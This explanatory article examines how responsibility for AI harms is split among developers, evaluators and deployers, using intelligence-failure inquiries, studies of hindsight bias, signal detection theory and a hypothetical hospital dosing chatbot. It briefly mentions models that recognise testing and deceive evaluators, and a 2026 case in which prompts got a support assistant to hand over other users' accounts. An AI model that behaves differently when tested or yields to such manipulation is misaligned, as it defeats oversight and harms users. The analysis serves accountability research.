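# Assigning blame for AI safety failures among developers, evaluators and deployers

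## What links a safety test to an AI harm, and who is responsible for each step?

Assigning blame for an AI safety failure means finding out whose mistake allowed an AI system to do harm. Three kinds of organisation are usually involved. The developer trains the AI model and decides whether to release it. The evaluator, which may be a team inside the developer or an outside body, tests the model for dangerous abilities or behaviour and reports the results. The deployer uses the system under its own authority, as a hospital does when it gives its nurses a chatbot. The harm tends to appear while the deployer is using the system, but the mistake that allowed it may have been made months earlier, in a test that missed something or in a decision to release the model despite the test results.

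Governments have faced a similar problem for decades. After a surprise attack, or a war over weapons that did not exist, an inquiry has to determine whether intelligence analysts were wrong or whether leaders misused or ignored sound analysis. This kind of inquiry, called a postmortem, establishes who knew what, when they knew it and what they did about it. Scholars have developed methods for conducting one. For example, *An analytical framework for postmortems of European foreign policy* (Ikani, Guttmann and Meyer, 2020) sets out six criteria for judging performance and three factors that soften the judgement. Before using these methods, an investigator of an AI harm needs to know the steps at which something could have gone wrong.

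### The chain from test to harm

A safety evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or tends to do, used to inform decisions about risk. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) gives an early account of how test results inform a risk assessment, which the developer uses to make decisions about training, release and security before reporting to outsiders. The results can come from the developer's own staff, outside researchers with access to the model, or an independent auditor. The full chain from test to harm also includes what happens between the model's release and someone getting hurt.

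| Step | Who acts | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Test design | Evaluator | Leaves out an ability, or a condition of use, that later matters |
| Result | Evaluator | Fails to draw out what the model can do, or scores its answers wrongly |
| Report | Evaluator | Claims more than the results support, or buries a warning |
| Release decision | Developer | Misreads the report, or reads it correctly and releases the model anyway |
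| Instructions | Developer | Omits a known limit, or words it too vaguely for anyone to act on |
| Use | Deployer | Disregards the instructions, or removes a safeguard |
| Harm | Deployer and developer | Miss the early signs, or stop the system too late |

*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, a guide from the first year of testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, shows why the early steps are harder than they look. Models' performance varied greatly from one area of hacking to another, so a low score in one area did not mean a model would score low in the rest. Evaluators also have to draw out a model's full ability with better prompts, extra training or added software tools, and the institute admitted that it was far from drawing out as much as a determined attacker might. A poor score may therefore mean that the model is weak or that the tester did too little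 to draw out its ability. Scores can also be too high, when evaluators tune their methods on the same tasks they later use for the test. Quick automated tests take a few days but give low confidence, while a thorough examination by experts can take several weeks, and the developer may want to launch before then.

For these reasons, the institute thought the science was too young for an outside evaluator to certify a model as safe. A developer is responsible for its own mistake if it treats a report that found no problems as a safety certificate.

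Responsibility passes from the evaluator to the developer at the release decision. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) lists three ways an evaluation can fail to serve its purpose: nobody detects the dangerous ability, somebody misunderstands what it means, or other priorities override an accurate result. The analysis is conceptual and isn't based on a particular incident, but the distinction helps in assigning responsibility. If an ability went undetected, the evaluator is usually responsible. If the developer released the model despite an accurate report, better testing would not have changed the outcome.

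Control shifts again after release. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) gives a rough guide to who can change what. Developers choose the training data and the model's design. Deployers choose the system's standing instructions, safeguards and audience, and users choose what to ask. Deployers base their choices partly on what the developer tells them in the instructions for use and the system card, which reports the model's test results and the developer's reasons for releasing it.

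### One harm, three different mistakes

In a hypothetical case, a hospital gives its nurses a chatbot that answers questions about medicines. A nurse asks for the dose of a painkiller for a four-year-old. The chatbot gives a figure ten times too high, the nurse follows it, and the child suffers lasting injury.

Suppose first that the evaluator is at fault. The developer asked it to test dosing advice for patients of all ages. The evaluator tested only adult doses, but reported that the advice was reliable without mentioning that it hadn't tested children's doses. The developer had no reason to doubt the report, and the hospital followed the developer's instructions exactly.

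Now suppose the developer is at fault for the same injury. The evaluator did test children's doses, found dangerous answers to 6 questions in 100, and put that on the first page of its report. To keep its launch date, the developer released the chatbot and left the finding out of the instructions, so the hospital had no way of knowing about it.

Finally, suppose the fault is the hospital's. The evaluator found the same 6 in 100, and the developer reported this to hospitals and told them not to use the chatbot for children unless a pharmacist checked every dose. The hospital switched the chatbot on in the children's ward and dropped the pharmacist's check because it slowed the nurses down.

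An investigator who saw only the chatbot's answer and the child's injury could not tell these cases apart. The investigator would also need the test plan, the report, the instructions and some record of how the ward used the system.

### Producers and consumers

Intelligence officials distinguish the "producers" of intelligence, who gather and judge the evidence, from its "consumers", the officials who act on it. Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who later ran the CIA's office for national estimates, used these terms in 1949. Davis, an analyst who served under Kent, writes in *The Kent-Kendall Debate of 1949* that Kent wanted analysts to supply expert knowledge and allowed them to lay out alternative courses of action, but left the choice to policymakers. The introduction to the CIA's *Intelligence Community and Policymaker Integration*, an anthology covering some 50 years, still uses Kent's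 terms.

A producer error is a mistake in gathering, judging or reporting evidence. A consumer error is a mistake in reading, weighing or acting on an assessment. "Intelligence failure" has no agreed definition, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy. Case studies have applied the term both to failures of prediction and to policymakers' failure to act. When assigning blame, it helps to reserve it for producer errors.

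Applied to AI, the scheme has two links. In the first, the evaluator produces an assessment and the developer consumes it. In the second, the developer produces the instructions and warnings that the deployer relies on. The evaluator that skipped children's doses made a producer error, and the hospital that dropped the pharmacist made a consumer error. The developer that hid the finding made both kinds of error, because it disregarded a sound report and then gave the hospital a misleading one.

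Some evidence suggests that knowledge of risk declines along the second link, from provider to deployer. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) compared 1,901 AI incidents with the risk warnings that the companies involved had given investors in US securities filings. Companies had already disclosed the relevant type of risk in 58% of incidents where they had provided the AI system, compared with 24% where they had only deployed it. One explanation the researchers offer is that deployers cover AI under general warnings about defective products, and so miss risks specific to AI, including changes that a provider makes without telling them. But companies write these filings for investors, so the gap is only weak evidence of what deployers knew.

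One company can be developer, evaluator and deployer if it trains a model, has its own staff test it, and builds it into its own product. Its testers may then feel pressure to report what their bosses want to hear, a problem Kent saw in intelligence work. He left the State Department in 1946 after it scattered his research staff among the policy bureaus, and he later warned that analysts absorbed by the policymakers they served would bend their findings towards what their bosses wished or feared. Yet he thought it even more dangerous for analysts to be too far from policy to be useful. AI evaluation has the same tension, because a developer's own researchers know the model best and have the deepest access to it. Shevlane and colleagues therefore see no substitute for internal testing. They propose a remedy similar to Kent's, an internal evaluation team that is independent of the people who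 build the model and reports directly to the company's leaders.

### Where the comparison is weak

A producer error is easier to establish in AI than in intelligence, provided someone has kept the version of the model that caused the harm. An evaluator can ask a model the same question a thousand times, and another evaluator can check the work. An intelligence analyst usually gets only one chance, because nobody can rerun the months before a war to see whether the warning signs would reappear.

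Intelligence analysts also study people who hide things and lie. Western services relied heavily on one unreliable Iraqi defector, as the War on the Rocks article describes. Models being tested have traditionally been more passive, though that may change. In 2023, Shevlane and colleagues already listed the ability to distinguish testing from real use, and to behave differently in each, as a dangerous capability. An evaluator testing such a model is closer to the analyst's position, and if the evaluator repeats the test, the model may simply deceive them again.

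AI evaluation also differs from intelligence work in how the tester relates to what it studies. A government pays for its intelligence services, but the foreign armies they study do not belong to it. A developer often pays for or runs the tests on its own product, and it has a financial stake in the result. Even an outside evaluator depends on the developer. The AI Security Institute asked developers for a version of the model without its safety training, technical discussions with their staff, and enough time before launch. If a developer refuses such requests and the evaluator then misses something, calling this a producer error wrongly blames the evaluator, at least if its report stated what it could not examine.

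The developer can also change the model being assessed. Willmoore Kendall, a political scientist who reviewed Kent's book, complained that intelligence officers treated the future as already fixed, when their job was to show leaders which events they could influence. Developers have far more influence over a model than any leader has over a foreign country, because they can retrain it, restrict it or delay it. That is a reason to hold them to a higher standard. It also means that a report may accurately describe a model that no longer exists. The institute considered doing most of its testing on earlier "proxy" models similar to the one due for release, but conceded that nobody had settled how similar they needed to be.

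The last weakness is in the producer-consumer scheme itself, and it appears even in intelligence work, where the scheme comes from. In *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978), quoted in an essay on the website E-IR, the political scientist Richard K. Betts wrote that the crucial mistakes have most often come from the decision makers who consume intelligence. But he also argued that analysis and decision interact, so no clean line separates an intelligence failure from a policy failure. Leaders shape what analysts look for, and a developer that sets the scope of a test likewise helps produce the result it later reads. The scheme works best for locating particular acts, such as leaving out a test or ignoring a page of a report, and less well for judging whole organisations guilty or innocent.

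### Cause, fault and liability

What caused the harm, who fell short of a reasonable standard, and who is legally liable are separate questions. In every version of the hospital case, the chatbot's release is what lawyers call a "but-for" cause, because the child would not have been harmed without it. Yet the developer that warned hospitals about children's doses did what anyone could reasonably ask of it. It is more useful to check whether the harm would still have happened if one party had acted properly and all else had stayed the same (the counterfactual test). If the hospital had kept its pharmacist, the pharmacist would very probably have caught the dose.

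People seem to separate cause from fault to some extent without training. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 159 people one of two stories about an AI system that hacks bank accounts. In one, the developer's tests had shown that the system could attack banks, the developer released it anyway to beat its competitors, and a malicious user ordered the hacking. Participants rated the user and the developer about equally as causes, but they blamed the user more and thought the developer was better able to foresee the harm. In the other story, the developer had run no security tests, and the user had asked only for money. The developer's ratings for cause and blame were almost the same as in the first story, which Carro and Lagnado take to mean that people judge ignoring a test much like never running one. However, the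 user also changed from malicious to innocent between the stories, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of testing.

In the mock-jury study *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), participants had to consider separately whether a party contributed to the harm, whether it intended the harm, whether it should have prevented it and whether it could have done so with reasonable effort. The last two questions concern fault, and answering them requires a standard of conduct for each party. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues for a demanding standard for developers. Tugboat operators had a duty to listen for weather warnings once radios were available, even if this was not customary in their trade. On this argument, a developer whose own safety logs already contain warning signs has even less excuse for ignoring them.

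Legal liability for negligence also requires a duty of care, a breach of that duty and resulting harm. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) notes that developers can argue that an autonomous system's actions were unforeseeable. They may also invoke the rule from the English *Bolam* case, under which professionals are not negligent if they follow a practice that a responsible body of their peers accepts, provided the practice withstands logical scrutiny. An inquiry might therefore criticise a developer for inadequate testing, but the developer might still win in court if others tested just as little. In the hospital case, the child's family would have to show that the evaluator owed the child a duty of care, even though its contract was with the developer. Where several parties are at fault, further rules determine how they share the damages.

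Legal roles do not quite match the everyday ones either. The EU AI Act defines providers and deployers in Article 3, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page. A provider develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts the system into service under its own name or trademark. A deployer uses an AI system under its authority, other than for personal, non-professional purposes. A hospital that commissions a chatbot and runs it under the hospital's own name can therefore be both, even if it has never trained a model. The Act does not define "evaluator". The nearest term is "conformity assessment body", an outside body that tests, certifies or inspects, but the AI Security Institute said it could not certify. An amendment in July 2026 kept the definitions of provider and deployer, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's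 *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy* shows, but postponed the rules for high-risk systems. The rules for systems listed in the Act's Annex III will apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a guide from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

Even with the Act's definitions, deciding who is the provider and who is the deployer takes judgement. When Allmendinger and colleagues had two AI models classify incidents this way, the models' labels matched closely for providers and less consistently for deployers. In April 2026 hackers used prompts to get Meta's AI support assistant to hand over other people's Instagram accounts. One public database lists both Meta and the hackers as deployers. Allmendinger and colleagues, who applied the Act's definitions, recorded only Meta, as both provider and deployer.

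## Why does a bad outcome not show who made the mistake?

An investigator usually starts work after someone has been hurt, and so knows an outcome that the developer, evaluator and deployer did not know when they made their decisions. Psychologists have found that knowing an outcome changes how people judge the decisions that came before it, even when they try to ignore it. Even without this bias, the outcome would not show how well an evaluator worked, because skilled evaluators sometimes miss dangers and poor ones sometimes catch them.

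### How knowing the outcome distorts judgement

Hindsight bias makes people who know an outcome overrate how predictable it was. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003, a reprint of his 1975 paper), 100 students in Jerusalem read a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814. One group of 20 read only the account. Four other groups of 20 also read a final sentence saying that one of four possible outcomes had happened. All the students then estimated, from the account, how likely each outcome had been. Those who had read no outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, compared with 57.2% among those who had read that the British won. False endings also raised the estimates, and students who had read that the war ended in stalemate without a peace settlement gave that result a 48.0% chance, compared with 32.3% among those who had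 read no outcome.

Fischhoff repeated the experiment with other events and students. In all 24 comparisons, people told that an outcome had occurred thought it more likely than people who weren't told, by 10.8 percentage points on average. Reading the outcome also changed which facts they thought important. In one group, students who had read of a British victory gave more weight to a line about British officers learning caution after defeats. An investigator may do the same with a company's emails. After a child's overdose, the one message mentioning children's doses looks like a clear warning, although it may have arrived among hundreds of messages about other risks.

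Telling people to disregard the outcome barely helped. When Fischhoff asked students to answer as if they didn't know what had happened, the gap was still 9.2 points. When he asked them to guess how students without that knowledge had answered, which is close to what an inquiry has to do, it was 8.7 points. *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one successful replication of his work and two failures. The success, a 2021 study with 890 participants, repeated the experiment in which people tried to ignore the outcome. One of the failures is from 2025, so the exact size of Fischhoff's effect is doubtful.

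Outcome bias is a separate error that affects how people rate a decision even when they know exactly how risky it was. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation on a 55-year-old man. It would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. The students gave the decision an average of 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. Of the last eight students, seven said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but they showed the bias anyway. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) reports the same bias in a replication with 692 people.

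The outcome is sometimes relevant to blame. Baron and Hershey point out that when a judge does not know what the decision maker knew, a bad result is some evidence that the risk was visible, and that this evidence matters most when decision makers have reason to hide what they knew. A child's injury is therefore a good reason to open an inquiry, and to be suspicious of a developer that will not hand over its test results. But once the investigator has the test plan, the results and the report, the injury adds very little evidence about how well the evaluator did its work.

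### Mistakes that sound work does not prevent

Some wrong assessments come from people who did their jobs properly. Betts argued in his 1978 article *Analysis, War, and Decision* that no reorganisation of the intelligence services could end intelligence failures, among which he included leaders' mistakes. *Are Intelligence Failures Inevitable?* (Trujillo, 2012) explains the three obstacles he saw. First, the evidence is ambiguous because it is scarce or conflicting. Second, analysts respond by hedging, which lets leaders pick whichever part of the assessment suits them. Third, reforms do not last unless the people who use intelligence see a practical benefit.

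The usual remedies also have drawbacks. If analysts treat every threat as real, governments spend heavily and become less alert to the threats that matter. If an agency appoints someone to argue against the prevailing view, colleagues can dismiss the argument because making it is that person's job. Betts concluded that such barriers "will make some incidence of failure inevitable". According to a CIA review of his later book *Enemies of Intelligence*, he still expected better analytic procedures to bring only marginal gains.

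Betts's argument is about how often failures happen over many years, so it doesn't justify excusing any particular one. A large hospital will lose some patients in surgery however good its staff are, but a surgeon who operates drunk is still at fault. The argument does show why finding a missed warning sign proves little. *Are Intelligence Failures Still Inevitable?* (2024) draws a second proposition from Betts's work, that accurate signals are always somewhere in the system before a major failure. If so, an inquiry will nearly always find one. Investigators need to find out how much that signal stood out at the time and how many similar signals were false alarms.

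*Why Intelligence Fails* (Jervis, 2010), a study of US intelligence on Iran before its 1979 revolution and on Iraq before the 2003 war, separates two meanings of "failure", which helps in deciding whether a mistake was avoidable. An assessment can fail in the sense that it doesn't match what people later learn, or in the sense that the work fell short of what one could expect from good intelligence. Jervis warns that investigators often reason backwards, taking a wrong answer as proof that the methods were flawed.

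The evaluator in the hospital case that never tested children's doses failed in both senses. Suppose instead that it had asked the chatbot 2,000 representative questions about children's doses, found no dangerous answers, and reported that result. The true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as about 0.15%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, nurses who asked 10,000 such questions a year would get about 15 dangerous answers. An injury would then show that the system was less safe than the test suggested, but the evaluator would have done nothing wrong, provided it did not claim more than the test could support.

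Jervis also separates gathering evidence from analysing it. In gathering, he distinguishes what an agency could have collected with the means it had from what it could have collected if people had chosen differently years earlier. The same distinction applies to an evaluator that had only a week for its tests. If another month would have exposed the danger, the investigator should ask who set the deadline.

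Better work does not always produce the right answer. Jervis thought that intelligence analysts had made significant errors on both Iran and Iraq, but that correcting those errors would have made their conclusions less certain without reversing them. An inquiry should therefore work out what a competent evaluator would have reported, which may differ from what turned out to be true.

### Skill and caution

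An evaluator can miss a danger because it is bad at telling dangerous models from safe ones, or because it demands a lot of evidence before it warns anyone. Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out signals from noise, separates these two causes. In *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, the psychologists Tetlock and Mellers apply it to analysts who predict which authoritarian governments will become unstable. Some unstable governments look stable and some stable ones look shaky, so analysts can't avoid mistakes and can choose only which kind to make more often. Analysts who warn at the slightest sign will miss few collapses but raise many false alarms, while those who wait for strong evidence will do the reverse.

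Signal detection theory uses a number called d-prime to measure discrimination, which is how well an assessor tells the two groups apart. The threshold is the level of suspicion at which the assessor gives a warning. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so only better discrimination can reduce both.

Suppose three evaluators each test the same 1,000 AI models, of which 100 are dangerous and 900 are safe. Each evaluator either warns about a model or passes it.

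| Evaluator | Dangerous models caught | Dangerous models missed | Safe models wrongly flagged | d-prime | Share of passed models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 20 | 90 (10%) | 2.1 | 2.4% |
| B | 50 | 50 | 15 (1.7%) | 2.1 | 5.3% |
| C | 50 | 50 | 90 (10%) | 1.3 | 5.8% |

D-prime is calculated by assuming that an evaluator's suspicion follows a bell curve for safe models and another of the same width, but with a higher average, for dangerous models. D-prime is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Evaluator A wrongly flags 10% of safe models, so its threshold is 1.28 standard deviations above the safe average. It catches 80% of dangerous models, so the same threshold is 0.84 below the dangerous average. Its d-prime is therefore 1.28 + 0.84 = 2.12. B catches exactly half the dangerous models, so its threshold is at their average. Its false alarm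 rate of 1.7% puts that threshold 2.12 above the safe average, so its d-prime is also 2.12. C also catches half, but its threshold is only 1.28 above the safe average, so its d-prime is 1.28.

Evaluators A and B are equally skilled, but B is slower to warn. C is less skilled than either. B and C each miss half of all dangerous models, while A misses one in five. An investigator therefore can't tell from a single miss whether the evaluator is like B or like C. The miss is also only weak evidence that the evaluator performs worse than A.

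B and C differ in how often they wrongly flag safe models. If each tested 50, B would flag about one and C about five. To tell them apart, an investigator needs records of cases in which nothing went wrong, and most inquiries never look at those. Jervis similarly complains that studies of intelligence analysis that examine only failures cannot show whether a practice that seems to have caused a failure was just as common in successes. The records can also be misleading, because when a developer blocks a model after a warning, nobody may ever find out whether the model was safe. A note in Betts's article describes a similar problem in intelligence. If a warning leads an enemy to call off an attack, the analysts who gave it appear to have been wrong.

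### Accountability ping-pong

Because a miss looks the same whatever its cause, critics often push for the wrong remedy. Tetlock and Mellers describe a cycle they call "accountability ping-pong". After a missed threat, critics attack an agency for failing to warn, so it lowers its threshold for issuing warnings. This leads to more false alarms, which damage its reputation, so it raises the threshold again and eventually misses another threat. Critics blamed US agencies for failing to piece together the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and then for reading too much into the evidence on Iraq's weapons.

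In the example, such criticism could make A act like B and B act like A, back and forth for years, without either getting better at recognising dangerous models. The cycle would be worse for C. At its present level of skill, C would have to flag about 300 of the 900 safe models to catch 80 dangerous ones, which would soon give developers good reason to ignore it.

People who raise false alarms can also lose influence. In May 1973 Israel's commanders thought an attack was more likely than they did in October, when one came. According to another note in Betts's article, the chief of staff had lost credibility by being wrong in May, so he could not persuade his colleagues when he was right in October.

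Tetlock and Mellers think agencies could escape the cycle by measuring their accuracy and testing which methods improve it. They admit that their curves of skill and error are speculative, because nobody knows how good the agencies are or how much better they could become. The cycle makes both harder to find out, because an agency that expects criticism either way has reason to keep its record vague.

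### When should a developer block a release?

The best threshold for blocking a model depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose that releasing a dangerous model does 20 units of harm and blocking a safe one does 1 unit, and let *p* be the probability that the model is dangerous. Releasing it has an expected harm of 20*p*. Blocking it has an expected harm of 1 − *p*, because blocking does harm only if the model is safe. The developer should therefore block the model when 20*p* is greater than 1 − *p*, or when *p* is greater than 1/21 (about 4.8%).

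This rule helps separate producer errors from consumer errors. If the evaluator reports a 10% risk and the developer releases the model, the developer makes a consumer error, because the expected loss from releasing is 2, compared with 0.9 from blocking. If the evidence supports 10% but the evaluator reports 2%, the evaluator makes a producer error. A developer with no reason to doubt the 2% figure is right to release, because the expected loss from releasing at that risk is 0.4.

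Now suppose the evidence did support 2%, the evaluator reported it accurately and the developer released the model. About one such model in 50 will turn out to be dangerous. Its release will be a cause of the harm, even though neither the evaluator nor the developer made a mistake. If a developer instead releases models at a true risk of 10%, nine out of ten will turn out to be safe. Each of those nine releases is still a consumer error, but an inquiry will probably examine only the release of the dangerous model. As Baron and Hershey note, people rarely set up commissions to study decisions that turned out well.

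A producer's error makes no difference to the release decision if the reported figure and the correct one fall on the same side of the threshold. If an evaluator tests carelessly and reports 2%, when careful testing would have produced 4%, it has fallen short of a reasonable standard. But the developer would have released the model at either figure, so the harm would have happened anyway.

A pass or warning alone can leave out the number the developer needs, which is the chance that the model is dangerous. With this ratio of losses, a pass from B is not enough to justify a release, because 5.3% of the models B passes are dangerous. Always following B's verdict would lead to 50 misses and 15 needless blocks, a total loss of 1,015 units, where one unit is the loss from a needless block. The total would be 900 if the developer blocked all 1,000 models and 490 if it followed A. An evaluator with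 A's skill could reduce the loss to about 370 by lowering its threshold until it caught 92 dangerous models and wrongly flagged about 220 safe ones. B is a better choice than A only if the loss from a missed danger is less than about two and a half times the loss from a needless block.

The figure of 20 is a value judgement that cannot be derived from testing a model. A developer that counted a missed danger as only five times worse than a needless block would have a threshold of one in six, or about 17%, and could release at 10% without breaking its own rule. An investigator could then criticise the ratio, especially if the developer would gain from the release while other people bore the harm. Such criticism is easier if the developer recorded its threshold before it saw the results, because otherwise it can choose a ratio afterwards that makes the release look reasonable.

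Evaluators can make it harder to tell who made the mistake by building their own values into the estimate. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes an "I-made-the-right-mistake" defence, in which analysts justify overstating a threat on the grounds that underestimating an enemy would be far worse. An evaluator that reports a 10% risk when the evidence supports 2% may mean well, but it has made a decision that belonged to the developer. It has also made a producer error, which is unlikely to prompt an inquiry because the usual result is that a safe model goes unused.

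### Scoring real forecasts

Judging skill requires scoring many assessments. Mandel and Barnes did this in a 2014 study of forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts. They used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gives a 90% chance to an event that then happens scores 0.1 squared, or 0.01. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

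The analysts did very well. *Judging political judgment*, a commentary on the study (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014), reports that more than half of their scores were 0 or 0.01. Mandel and Barnes concluded that the analysts were well calibrated, meaning that events happened about as often as they had predicted, and that they were good at distinguishing what would happen from what would not. This counts against the idea that predicting world affairs is hopeless. Tetlock's earlier research had found experts much less accurate, but many of those forecasts were for five or more years ahead. Of the Canadian forecasts, 59% were for less than six months ahead and 96% were for less than a year.

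Tetlock and Mellers doubt that anyone can compare such scores across studies, because some questions are much easier than others. The weather is easier to forecast in Phoenix, where it seldom changes, than in St Louis. Experts in the Canadian study classed 55% of the questions as "harder", but they did so after the events, when hindsight bias could make a difficult question look easy. The same doubt would apply to an AI evaluator's score. A team that tested only small, weak models could pass them all and have an almost perfect record.

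A good average can also hide the mistakes that matter most. Betts's article repeats a story about a British Foreign Office official who served from 1903 to 1950. He reputedly said that colleagues had predicted war to him every year, that he had denied it each time, and that he had been wrong only twice. An evaluator that passed all 1,000 models in the example would be right 900 times. The Brier score does not correct for this, because it penalizes overestimating and underestimating a risk equally. It measures the quality of the estimates, and the developer still has to weigh the consequences of each kind of error.

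### Does judging the process excuse bad results?

If investigators judge people by what they did with the information they had, an organisation that follows every procedure might cause repeated harm and escape blame. Tetlock and Mellers's 2011 chapter sets out this objection and the replies to it. Procedures can become rituals for deflecting criticism, and analysts may try to look rigorous instead of trying to understand the world. Rewarding accurate results gives them more freedom to find methods that work, and some protection to dissenters who turn out to be right.

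But people can also manipulate results. When the food company Heinz paid managers bonuses only if earnings rose each year, some changed the timing of shipments and paid early for services to produce the rise, at a cost to the company. Analysts could raise their accuracy scores by taking on easy questions. It also seems unfair to punish analysts for events that nobody could have foreseen.

*Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (Chang, Atanasov and colleagues, 2017) tested the two approaches in a forecasting tournament. Over ten months, 1,850 people could answer up to 137 questions about world events, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile by a certain date. All had the same training in good forecasting practice. The researchers randomly assigned them to be judged on accuracy, on the quality of their process, or on an equal mix of both. They then averaged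 each group's forecasts and scored them on a version of the Brier scale from 0 to 2, where always answering 50% to a yes-or-no question earns 0.5.

The group judged on accuracy scored 0.28, the mixed group 0.30 and the process group 0.33, where lower scores are better. The advantage of judging people on accuracy grew during the tournament, which suggests that forecasters were learning from their results. Differences between individual forecasters were smaller than those between the group averages. A separate group that answered to nobody did much worse, at 0.41, but that comparison is less reliable because the researchers did not randomly assign people between it and the other three groups.

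These results give the objection some force, though they depend partly on how the researchers measured good process. Half of the process score counted activity, including how many forecasts people made and how many links they put in their explanations, and the other half came from ratings by other forecasters. Chang and colleagues accept that better guidelines might have produced a different result. Judging process also had a benefit, because readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of their encounters with the process group's explanations, compared with 8.2% for the accuracy group's. That could matter for an evaluator, whose report is useless if the developer doesn't act on it.

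The tournament also gave its forecasters frequent feedback, which AI evaluators usually lack. Forecasters judged on accuracy received a new score about three times a month, on questions with clear answers, while an evaluator that passes a model may wait a year to hear of any harm. Evaluators could build a comparable record by regularly testing models whose dangers others had already established, without knowing which models those were. An investigator could then judge an evaluator's skill from its results. Without such a record, the investigator has a single outcome and has to rely mainly on the test plan, the report and what the developer did after reading it.

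## How did the Iraq inquiries separate wrong intelligence from misused intelligence?

In March 2003 a US-led coalition invaded Iraq. Its leaders said Saddam Hussein's government had chemical and biological weapons and was working on nuclear ones. Searchers later found some old munitions but no stockpile and no active weapons programme. The US Senate's intelligence committee separately examined the agencies that produced the intelligence and the leaders who used it. In 2004 it compared the agencies' conclusions with the reports they were based on, and in 2008 it compared officials' public statements with the agencies' conclusions.

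### Checking the agencies against their own evidence

The first comparison centred on the National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a formal statement of the agencies' joint view. Senators had asked for it before voting on the war, and the agencies finished it in under three weeks. They sent it to no outside experts, according to the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004). One senior official defended this by saying outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus".

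Committee staff, many of them former analysts, read tens of thousands of pages and interviewed more than 200 people. They looked for reports that supported each judgement in the estimate. If they found too few, they asked the agencies for more, and they also asked for any contrary intelligence. They tried to ignore post-war discoveries until they had finished with the pre-war material. Hindsight bias makes that hard, but checking whether a report supports a particular sentence leaves less room for it than asking whether analysts should have known better.

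The committee found that most of the estimate's main judgements, though not the one on missiles, overstated the evidence or had no support in it. The committee thought it reasonable to suspect that Iraq had kept some old chemical and biological weapons, since it had lied to United Nations inspectors and never fully accounted for its stocks. But the analysts wrote that Iraq "has" such weapons, presenting their judgement as established fact.

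The committee traced this overconfidence to a shared assumption that Iraq's weapons programmes were active and growing. Iraq used front companies to import goods with both civilian and military uses. Analysts took the secrecy as a sign of weapons work, although Iraq bought harmless goods the same way. When UN inspectors returned in November 2002, they found no weapons work at a vaccine institute named in the estimate. Analysts attributed this to the inspectors' inexperience.

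### Checking the speeches against the agencies

The Senate Intelligence Committee published its second comparison four years later, in its *Report on Whether Public Statements Regarding Iraq by U.S. Government Officials* (2008). According to Crail's *Senate Committee Completes Iraq Intel Probe*, the committee compared five major speeches, and other statements senior officials made between the summer of 2002 and the invasion, with hundreds of finished intelligence documents from before 19 March 2003. President George W. Bush gave three of the speeches, Vice President Dick Cheney one and Secretary of State Colin Powell one.

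The report described what searchers found after the war, but the committee based none of its 16 conclusions on those findings. It judged officials' statements by whether intelligence supported them, so an official who faithfully repeated an agency's mistake passed, while one who guessed correctly without any intelligence would have failed.

Rockefeller (2008), the committee's chairman, told the Senate in his speech *Prewar Iraq Intelligence* that the committee "renders no judgment as to why" a statement lacked support. The comparison therefore can't show whether an unsupported statement came from a lie, a misreading or a speechwriter's carelessness.

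The committee also examined only part of what a consumer does with intelligence. It looked at Bush's speeches, in which he passed an assessment on to Congress and the public, much as a developer does when it writes instructions for a deployer. It did not examine how he weighed the intelligence in private when deciding whether to go to war.

### Three claims

Bush said in September 2002 that Iraq "possesses biological and chemical weapons". The Los Angeles Times' *Verdict mixed on Iraq claims* reports that the committee considered such statements largely consistent with intelligence at the time. Also in September, the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) wrote that it had no direct information but that Iraq "probably" had chemical agents in munitions. Bush's wording was firmer, but within weeks the agencies were just as firm, and their October estimate gave the judgement "high confidence".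 The intelligence agencies therefore made the main error about whether Iraq had these weapons.

The October estimate stated that Iraq had "begun renewed production" of mustard gas and three nerve agents. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that analysts had inferred this mainly from suspicious shipments at a site called al Musayyib in the spring of 2002. They reasoned that if Iraq was moving chemical munitions, it must have made chemicals to fill them. The agencies also had seven reports of new production, but analysts did not consider them highly reliable. The estimate named those four chemicals because Iraq had made them before and analysts thought it still could. The same shipments led analysts to raise their estimate of Iraq's chemical weapons stockpile from 100 tons or less to as much as 500 tons.

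No earlier assessment that the committee saw had gone so far. In September the DIA thought that Iraq had "likely" resumed some production, but admitted that it lacked conclusive proof. According to Rockefeller, Bush and Cheney left out this kind of doubt when they spoke about chemical production before the October estimate. That omission was a consumer error, but an official who made the same claim after the estimate was repeating what the agencies said, so the error was the producers'. An investigator therefore needs the date of a statement as well as its wording to assign the error.

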